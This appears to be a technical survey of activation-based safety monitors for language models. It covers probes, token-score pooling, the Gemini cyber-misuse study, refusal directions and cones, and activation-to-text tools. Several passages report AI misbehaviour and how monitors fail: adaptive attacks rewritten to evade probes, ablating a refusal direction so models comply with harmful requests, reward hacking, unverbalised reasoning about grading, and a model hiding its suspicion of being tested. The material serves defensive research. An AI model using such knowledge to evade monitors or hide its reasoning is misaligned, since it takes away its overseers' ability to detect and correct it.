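For example, suppose the class averages differ by 2 in each of two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights both numbers equally. Dividing by the variances, 1 and 16, gives (2, 0.125), which gives the noisy second number little weight. If the numbers are normally distributed, this raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.93. The angle between the two vectors is 41 degrees. Owen and Roediger prove that this angle is always below 90 degrees if the classes overlap, their averages differ, and no number in the data is redundant.

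Activations often violate the overlap condition, because a flat boundary can almost always perfectly separate a few hundred examples with 4,096 numbers each, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a probe has found a concept. Logistic regression also has no finite solution in this case, because larger weights always reduce the loss further, so developers add a penalty on large weights. Bajwa and Poesio do this after rescaling each number to mean 0 and variance 1 across the training set.

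Neither method is always the better detector. Marks and Tegmark found logistic regression more accurate on the smallest LLaMA-2 model but about equally accurate on the larger ones. Bajwa and Poesio found it better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations but worse at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

The vector that best detects a concept also need not point in the concept's own direction. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its vector to reduce the interference. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding probe vectors to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the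 difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both classified the test statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its vector is the direction the model uses.

### How the scores differ from cosine similarity

The opening section used averages of (5, 2, 0) for forbidden inputs and (5, 0, 0) for permitted ones. The difference-of-means probe for them has w = (0, 2, 0) and b = −2. Below are its scores for four activations, with the cosine between each activation and w:

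| Activation | Cosine with w | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| (5, 2, 0) | 0.37 | 2 |
| (10, 4, 0) | 0.37 | 6 |
| (20, 3, 0) | 0.15 | 4 |

Doubling the length of (5, 2, 0) triples the probe's score and leaves the cosine unchanged. The last activation contains more of the concept than (5, 2, 0), but also much more of everything else. The probe flags it, but a cosine filter with a threshold of 0.2 does not. Which result is right depends on whether the amount of the concept matters or its share of the whole.

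A probe's boundary is a flat plane that the offset b can move any distance from the origin, whereas a cosine threshold always produces a cone with its tip at the origin. This makes the probe easier to fit to activations with a large shared component, like the 5 in the example.

Logistic regression also gives less weight to directions in which the data vary for unrelated reasons, while plain cosine similarity treats all directions alike. Marks and Tegmark show that multiplying by C⁻¹ is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, then taking the dot product with the difference of means. But they apply this correction only to test data from the same source as the training data. In data from other sources, the unrelated variation may differ, and weights fitted to the training data can then make the probe less accurate.

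### From token scores to one verdict

A prompt with n tokens produces n scores, s₁ to sₙ. There are several common ways to combine them:

- **Mean:** (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. For a linear probe, this equals the score of the average activation.
- **Last token:** sₙ alone, on the assumption that the model has gathered the relevant information there.
- **Maximum:** the highest single score.
- **Moving average:** mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁, so that older tokens count less and less. The verdict uses the highest value of m.
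- **Rolling windows:** the highest mean over any stretch of, say, 10 neighbouring tokens.
- **Attention:** a weighted average Σ aⱼ vⱼ. One learned vector produces the token values, vⱼ = v · xⱼ, and another produces the weights, aⱼ = e^(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q · xₖ).

The moving average is convenient while a model is still writing, because the monitor stores only one number between tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a sliding-window average in training and a moving average in use.

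Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 consecutive harmful tokens score +4 and the other 9,950 score −1. The mean is (200 − 9,950)/10,000, or about −0.98, so a detector with a threshold of 0 misses the request. The mean would be positive only if the whole prompt had fewer than 250 tokens. The same dilution hides a small forbidden object in a CLIP embedding, but it can be much greater in a long prompt than in a crowded picture.

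The second column shows results for a harmless prompt of the same length, in which one stray token scores +4. For attention, the example assumes that tokens scoring +4 get e⁸ times the weight of the others.

| Method | 50 harmful tokens in a row | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5) | 4.00 | 1.5 |
| Best 10-token window | 4 | −0.5 |
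| Attention | 3.69 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0, only the rolling window classifies both prompts correctly. It can still miss harmful content spread thinly over a conversation, because a window needs at least three tokens at +4 to score above 0.

An attention probe still averages over tokens, so in a long enough prompt the other tokens can together outweigh the harmful ones. If the prompt with the 50 harmful tokens grows to a million tokens, the score falls to −0.35. An attention probe can therefore work well at the lengths used in training and fail on much longer inputs.

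The best way to combine information across tokens also depends on where in the text the evidence lies. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences. On their test data, attention, the mean, and an average weighted by the scores themselves did best, and using only the last token did worst. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.

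Some errors in learned attention are easy to see. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" had a high value, but most of the attention weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

Another option is to change what the model reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction to classify the input, read the activation at its last token, and then remove the instruction so that it cannot affect the reply. On types of data left out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe had little room to improve. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain in ranking seems to come from the request to classify. Such instructions also helped probes that combine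 many tokens.

### Why a maximum raises false alarms on long texts

A harmless text becomes more likely to trigger a maximum with every token, because each one is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token has a probability r of exceeding the threshold, independently of the rest, then

probability of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at one in a million, a text of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Keeping the rate at 1% for the longer text would require an r of about one in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so real rates will differ, but they will still rise with length. Taking the mean makes false alarms less likely as the text gets longer, because stray scores tend to cancel out.

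A rolling window reduces false alarms because one odd token rarely lifts a ten-token window above the threshold. But a long text still has many windows, so the developer has to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a softer version that averages over windows, giving more weight to those with high scores.

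### The Gemini study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested these methods on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. This is a difficult category because legitimate security work involves very similar questions. The team used nine test sets:

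| Test set | Contents | Similar data in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Everyday coding requests | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Conversations about security that stay harmless | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests with whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
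| Short attacks | Attack requests of under 10,000 tokens | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and escalate | Yes |
| Long attacks | Attack requests placed before, after or between code repositories | No |
| Existing jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by known methods for getting past safeguards | No |
| Adaptive attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to avoid detection | No |

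Kramár and colleagues report a small training set of 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, though their overview of the data also lists hard negatives as training material. They left out long inputs because a prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations, and training with such prompts took 22 times the computing resources. The probes read one layer, halfway through the model. For each design, the team trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

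They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The team weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on hard negatives at 2. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a small false alarm rate on ordinary prompts would affect many innocent users. The team considered an occasional flag on a security question acceptable.

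Suppose one threshold gives false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, while a lower threshold gives false alarms on 1.5% and misses 4%. Counting only these two errors, the weighted averages are (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12)/55 = 1.55% and (50 × 1.5 + 5 × 4)/55 = 1.73%. The rule picks the first threshold, although it misses three times as many attacks.

### What the probes caught and missed

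These are selected results, as percentages. The last column is the overall weighted error on the test sets.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed adaptive attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.55 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
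| MultiMax (maximum) | 7.76 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 1.72 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The moving average, with weights learned in the same way, caught nearly all of them but flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security. The rolling-window probe that the team selected for further tests avoided both failures, even though its training data included no long inputs.

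Nearly all the miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so this test set apparently contained 231 prompts. The selected probe would then have missed 7 of them, and the averaged probe would have missed 229. The selected probe's exact miss rate is uncertain, but that uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the two probes.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, ordinary attention raised no false alarms on long inputs but missed 87.88% of the attacks, which fits the dilution in the worked example. This contradicts their stated reason for moving away from it, that it raises too many alarms on long inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs as well cut the misses to 1.34% and the weighted error to 2.38%.

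MultiMax applies several learned scoring vectors, or heads, to every token, then adds up the highest score from each head. Taking the maximum caused false alarms, as one would expect. A version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless for long inputs.

No method was best on every test set. Flash, which read the text with a fixed instruction to detect misuse, missed about half as many multi-turn and adaptive attacks as the selected probe. But it missed more long attacks and more existing jailbreaks (8.74% against 2.41%), and flagged about twice as many short hard negatives (14.09% against 6.71%). In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for deception. A single improved probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after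 the fact raised it by 0.108. They recommend building probes for specific threats.

Flash's overall lead over the selected probe depends on how much worse a missed attack is considered than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through, so they raised it to 5. With the original weight, the probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash.

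Adaptive attacks remained effective against every classifier that kept false alarms low. Even Flash missed a fifth of the attacks, and the selected probe missed more than two fifths. The one probe that missed fewer than 5% flagged 43.97% of the ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Which parts are no longer linear

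The selected probe first transforms each activation with a small neural network, which has two layers of width 100 and uses the ReLU function to replace negative numbers with zero. Ten attention heads then compute a value and a weight for each token. The values are dot products between the transformed activations and learned vectors. The probe takes a weighted average of the values within every window of 10 tokens, and the score is the highest of these averages. The ReLU network, the attention weights and the maximum over windows are all non-linear, so the score does not correspond to any single direction in the model's activations, such as a concept vector.

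AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. The best one multiplies its token scores by learned gates, then uses both the highest and lowest values in the prompt. Its results are statistically indistinguishable from those of the selected probe.

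These probes are good evidence that Gemini's activations contain information about cyber misuse, but weaker evidence for the first of the five premises, that the concept has its own direction. The main results don't include a rolling-window probe with purely linear token scores, so they don't show how much the ReLU network contributed.

Training settings may also have held back the linear probes. On 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUC of 0.814 and their best designs reached 0.975, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. They attribute their linear probe's low score to settings they had tuned for larger probes. A better-trained linear probe might therefore have narrowed the gap on the cyber data, particularly for short inputs. It would still have had trouble with long inputs if it averaged over every token.

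### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Engels, one of the Gemini study's authors, wrote in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification, but counted efficiency among the probe's possible advantages. A cascade makes use of that advantage by running the probe on everything and the language model only on the doubtful cases. In the Gemini study it has two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

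- if the probe's score is at or below t₀, the prompt passes;
- if it is at or above t₁, the system flags the prompt;
- if it lies between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to Flash and raises the cost. The error was lowest when Flash decided about 8% of the cases (about 3% according to an appendix). Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was already more reliable than Flash when its score was extreme. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can have a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the team drew the cost-error curve by trying many thresholds on the test data.

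McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result with different models and a different rule. They sent the prompts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second monitor, then averaged the two scores. When the second monitor was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it only 40% of the prompts worked as well as having it check all of them without the probe. Some monitors that were weaker than the probe still improved results when combined with it, which suggests that they made different mistakes from the probe.

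A probe can be useful in a cascade even if its errors would be unacceptable in a filter that acts alone. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe caught far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Users would not tolerate so many wrongly blocked requests, but in a cascade a false alarm from the probe only leads to another check.

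## Other ways of monitoring internal representations

A linear probe needs labelled examples and can detect a concept only along one direction. Researchers have tried to avoid both limits, usually by making a different assumption about how the model stores the concept.

### Reading vectors

Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023 as a way to find and change concepts such as honesty and fairness in a model's activations. Their method for finding a concept, linear artificial tomography, needs no labels. The researcher puts each text into a prompt that names the concept, for example by asking whether the passage contains harassment, and records the activation at the last token. The researcher then subtracts these activations in pairs. The reading vector is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. A new text's score is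 the dot product of its activation with that vector.

Using the first principal component of the activations as the reading vector works if the concept causes more of the variation than anything else. Suppose the activations vary along the concept with a standard deviation of 1 and, independently, along text length with a standard deviation of 3. The first principal component then follows length, and the reading vector is useless for detecting the concept. If naming the concept in the prompt raises its standard deviation to 4, the first principal component follows the concept instead. A difference of class means would find the concept in both cases, as long as the forbidden texts weren't also longer.

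In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tested reading vectors on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The vectors sometimes matched supervised probes when labelled examples were scarce, but they did no better than asking GPT-4o whether the text contained the concept. Zou and colleagues had found that reading vectors did better than asking the model when they tested Llama 2 models. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the results differ because GPT-4o is better than Llama 2 at answering the question.

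### From a refusal direction to a refusal cone

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations determines whether it refuses a request. They found the direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful ones. Removing it from the activations led models to answer requests they normally refuse. This was encouraging for monitoring because tracking refusal might require only one vector.

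Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many such directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little effect on answers to harmless prompts. They then looked for N vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, such that every mixture with non-negative weights also worked:

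R = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 }, leaving out the zero vector

Such a set is a cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it has the shape of a room's corner. The team tested 256 vectors from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tried. The weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and in the smallest Gemma model performance dropped markedly above four dimensions.

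If activations can express a concept anywhere in such a cone, a detector with one concept vector may miss part of it. If the detector uses b₁, an activation along b₂ scores 0, because the edges of the cone are orthogonal. The best single vector is the middle of the cone, (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N, which has a cosine of 1/√N with each edge, or 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three and 0.45 in five. With this vector, a cosine threshold of 0.5 would cover all of a three-dimensional cone but miss the edges of a five-dimensional one.

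A single linear probe along the cone's middle vector can still be useful, because that vector has a positive dot product with everything in the cone. The probe responds to every form of the concept, though less strongly near the edges. In five dimensions, an activation on an edge must be about 2.2 times as long as one in the middle to get the same score. The developer could also score each edge separately and use the highest score, but this would cause more false alarms. If each of five scores independently exceeds its threshold for 1% of permitted inputs, the combination flags 4.9% of them.

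These calculations assume that the activations of real requests spread through the cone, which is less certain than the cone's existence. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for vectors that change a model's behaviour, and Marks and Tegmark's work on truth showed that such vectors can differ from those that best detect a concept. Refusing a request also differs from recognising that it is harmful.

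The difference-of-means direction contained more than refusal. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent lowered the score only to 56.7.

Two concept vectors at right angles, with a cosine of 0, may still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues took a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means and removed one of the two at a time. Removing either one lowered the other's cosine with the activations in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. The team then looked for directions that could be removed while leaving each other's cosines almost unchanged at every layer. They still found several that controlled refusal, which suggests that more than one mechanism is involved.

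### Distance from normal activations

A developer with no forbidden examples can collect activations from ordinary use and flag whatever lies too far from them. Let μ be the average of these activations and C their covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average normal activation, relative to how much normal activations vary in each direction. If the activation's components vary independently, we divide each component's difference from its average by its standard deviation, square the results, add them up and take the square root.

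For example, suppose normal activations have an average of (4, 0), and their two numbers vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5.

| Activation | Cosine with the average | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | 0.89 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 3.04 | 1.41 |

The activations (1, 0.5) and (4, 2) point in the same direction, so their cosines with any vector are equal. But (1, 0.5) is unremarkable, while the second coordinate of (4, 2) hardly varies across activations and is four standard deviations from its average. Euclidean distance is misleading too, because it puts (4, 2) closest to the average. If the activations follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, the share beyond a Mahalanobis distance d is e^(−d²/2), which is 37% for (1, 0.5), 14% for (10, 0) and 0.03% for (4, 2). A threshold of d = 3 would catch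 only (4, 2) among these three and flag 1.1% of normal activations.

C is harder to estimate and invert for real activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,097 examples has no inverse. With so few examples, the developer has to reduce the number of dimensions or add a constant to the variances.

The more basic limitation is that distance from the average measures how unusual an input is, not whether it is forbidden. The method may therefore flag a harmless prompt in a rare language and miss a forbidden request in plain English that lies close to the average. It can work even if the forbidden concept has no direction, but only if forbidden inputs look different from everything users normally send.

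A developer who has examples of both classes can compute a distance to each. If the classes share a covariance matrix, comparing the squared distances gives the same linear rule as logistic regression on normally distributed data. If each class has its own matrix, the squared terms don't cancel, and the boundary is curved.

### Polynomial probes

A curved boundary can separate classes that a flat one cannot. Suppose the forbidden activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the permitted ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe classifies all four correctly, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the forbidden activations and −1 for the permitted ones.

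Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of this kind to an ordinary linear probe. For a prompt whose activations average z, the score is

P(z) = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (z · uₖᵣ)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The powers contain the products. In the example above, z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)², which takes two vectors u. For activations with 4,096 numbers, a separate weight for every pair would require 16.8 million weights, while 64 vectors require about 262,000.

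Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part of a polynomial classifier first and freeze it, then train the second-order terms to correct its errors, and so on up to the fifth order. Each stage is a working classifier, so the monitor can stop early. It turns the score into a probability and adds another order only if that probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, the monitor would stop after the linear stage for a prompt at 0.95 but add the second-order terms for one at 0.6. This is a cascade within a single classifier, without a second language model. On Gemma 3 27B, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

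The team trained these classifiers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones, and tested them on its 1,700 test prompts. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Model | Linear probe, validation | Linear probe, test | Small neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
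| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial improved on the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, although Oldfield and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in accuracy for particular categories of harm. The linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test data than on the validation data, which was a random part of the training set, and the polynomial's score dropped by about as much. The choice of data evidently mattered far more here than the shape of the boundary. The results also give some support to the premise of a single direction, since curving the boundary added so little.

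### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The one Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o has about 512,000 vectors, or features, and uses 64 per token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A probe could then use only the few features relevant to a category, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce.

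In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each dataset, they selected the Gemma 2 9B features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

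Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a developer would gain from having autoencoder probes as an extra option. The developer picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and then uses it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this developer would have picked the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up with a slightly lower average AUC than without that option. The extra option also brought no average improvement when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, plain logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes.

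An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for autoencoder features, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too easy to beat. In their own tests, when both kinds of probe read only the last token, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the share to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading a single token. When they added an attention probe that read every token to the ordinary probes, the share fell to 8.7%.

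This may explain why Tillman and Mossing got better results from autoencoders. On GPT-4o, probes on each autoencoder feature's maximum across the text beat probes on raw activations in most of their tests, but the raw-activation probes used only the last token. Taking maximums or averages of the raw activations made those probes worse, but Tillman and Mossing did not try attention. Some of the autoencoder's advantage therefore probably came from using more of the text.

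Features with a clear meaning can fail in new settings. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for living rooms that identified prompts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. On eight datasets with changes of language, names or style, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. Tillman and Mossing also found that autoencoder probes transferred poorly from English to other languages.

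Autoencoder features make it easier to check what a probe relies on. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A probe trained on this dataset could score well while learning little about how ChatGPT writes. The team also found this flaw using ordinary logistic regression, by running the probe on other text and looking at where it responded most.

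### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text. David and Fomin later used this method on smaller models. It requires only that the model can work out whether the concept is present when asked, whereas a plain probe relies on the concept being present along some direction after the model has read the text.

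Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, about 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers to factual questions, and about 10,000 film reviews. Prompted probes were the best choice overall when there were few labelled examples. With more examples, the autoencoder probes caught up, and all the probes could outperform GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answers. Adding labelled examples to the question didn't improve GPT-4o's answers, and tended to make them worse for harassment and violence. Prompted probes also transferred well from English to other languages.

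The drawback is that the model has to process the text again. Putting the question at the end limits the extra computation, because the model can reuse the same pass over the text for every category. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens and ten questions of 40 tokens each, the model processes 2,000 + 10 × 40 = 2,400 tokens. If part of each question came before the text, the model would have to reprocess the text for every category, for a total of 10 × 2,040 = 20,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the whole question at the end worked almost as well.

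Combining methods improved results little. Prompted probes on autoencoder features did about as well as the better method alone, and so did prompted probes that also used GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer. A developer who can train a separate monitor may not need these methods, since Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best results for harassment and violence.

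### Topics in the input and states of the model

Labels for deception are harder to check than labels for violence. A person can tell whether a text is violent by reading it, but the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represented as true, and nobody can look that up directly. A probe for deception can therefore be no more trustworthy than the method that produced its labels.

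Bajwa and Poesio took their labels from the system prompt, so their probe may be responding to the instruction to deceive. That instruction would be absent if a model deceived someone unprompted.

Tillman and Mossing labelled GPT-4o's factual answers with an answer key. All their probes were much better at recognising wrong answers than GPT-4o was when asked directly, so the activations contained information that GPT-4o did not use in its replies. But wrong answers can be sincere, so these labels do not separate lies from honest mistakes. Tillman and Mossing also kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. A probe could do well on these by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the answer.

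In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes to detect strategic deception. In one version, they ask the model a follow-up question and measure its activations at that point. According to Tillman and Mossing, the probes performed strongly and often beat methods that use only the model's text. Natarajan and colleagues later found that different types of deception call for different probes, which suggests that deception has no single direction.

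Tillman and Mossing warn that the monitoring question could prompt a deceptive model to hide its deception. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the text. Tillman and Mossing take the good results on wrong answers as a sign that this isn't yet a problem, but GPT-4o had no known incentive to hide its mistakes, so the experiment was not a hard test of this risk.

In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Researchers can sometimes see the exploit in the code the model writes, but the model may represent the grader internally without mentioning it in its output.

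Monitoring internal states becomes more important as models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

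### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only what its developer chose to look for. Other tools turn an activation into words, so a researcher can notice something unexpected.

The Jacobian lens is an Anthropic method for reading out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here describing how small changes to an activation affect what the model computes later. The lens averages these matrices over many tokens to get one linear map per layer. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that some tokens add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more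 reliably.

Other researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations. These models, known as activation oracles, need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using two copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second copy, which has fewer layers, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. Training reduces

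loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. Because this alone would not keep the descriptions readable, the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the first for drifting too far.

The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so a rare forbidden concept could be in the part they miss. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. The training method could explain this, since a wrong detail on the right theme may still lead to nearly the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually correct, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur over several neighbouring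 tokens.

Researchers have already used the descriptions to investigate models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating weak evidence as a sign that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, the method also revealed unwritten reasoning about how the work would be graded.

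Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases in which Claude suspected that it was being tested but did not say so. No one can check this suspicion directly, so they examined whether mentions of testing in the descriptions varied as expected. These mentions were more common for evaluations than for real use, and less common after the team made the evaluations more realistic. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude never voiced the suspicion. The rate for real use was 4%, so the lowest of these rates may be little more than noise.

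Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now prioritises work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. He thinks that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is becoming more urgent, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on finding out what a model was thinking when it acted.

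## Uneven embedding spaces and what cosine similarity measures

A fixed cosine threshold works only if unrelated inputs score below it. In many models, unrelated inputs score high because of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions. One main cause is a large component that all the vectors share. It raises every score but mostly keeps the order the same, so a developer can correct for it by raising the threshold. The other main cause is that the vectors vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. Those directions then determine which inputs look similar, and changing the threshold doesn't help.

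### How a shared mean raises every score

Let μ be the average of all the vectors a model produces, and write two unrelated inputs as x = μ + u and y = μ + v. The parts u and v average zero and are independent of each other. Then

x · y = |μ|² + μ · v + u · μ + u · v

The last three terms average zero. If σ² is the average squared length of u and v, each input has a squared length of about |μ|² + σ², so

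expected cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²)

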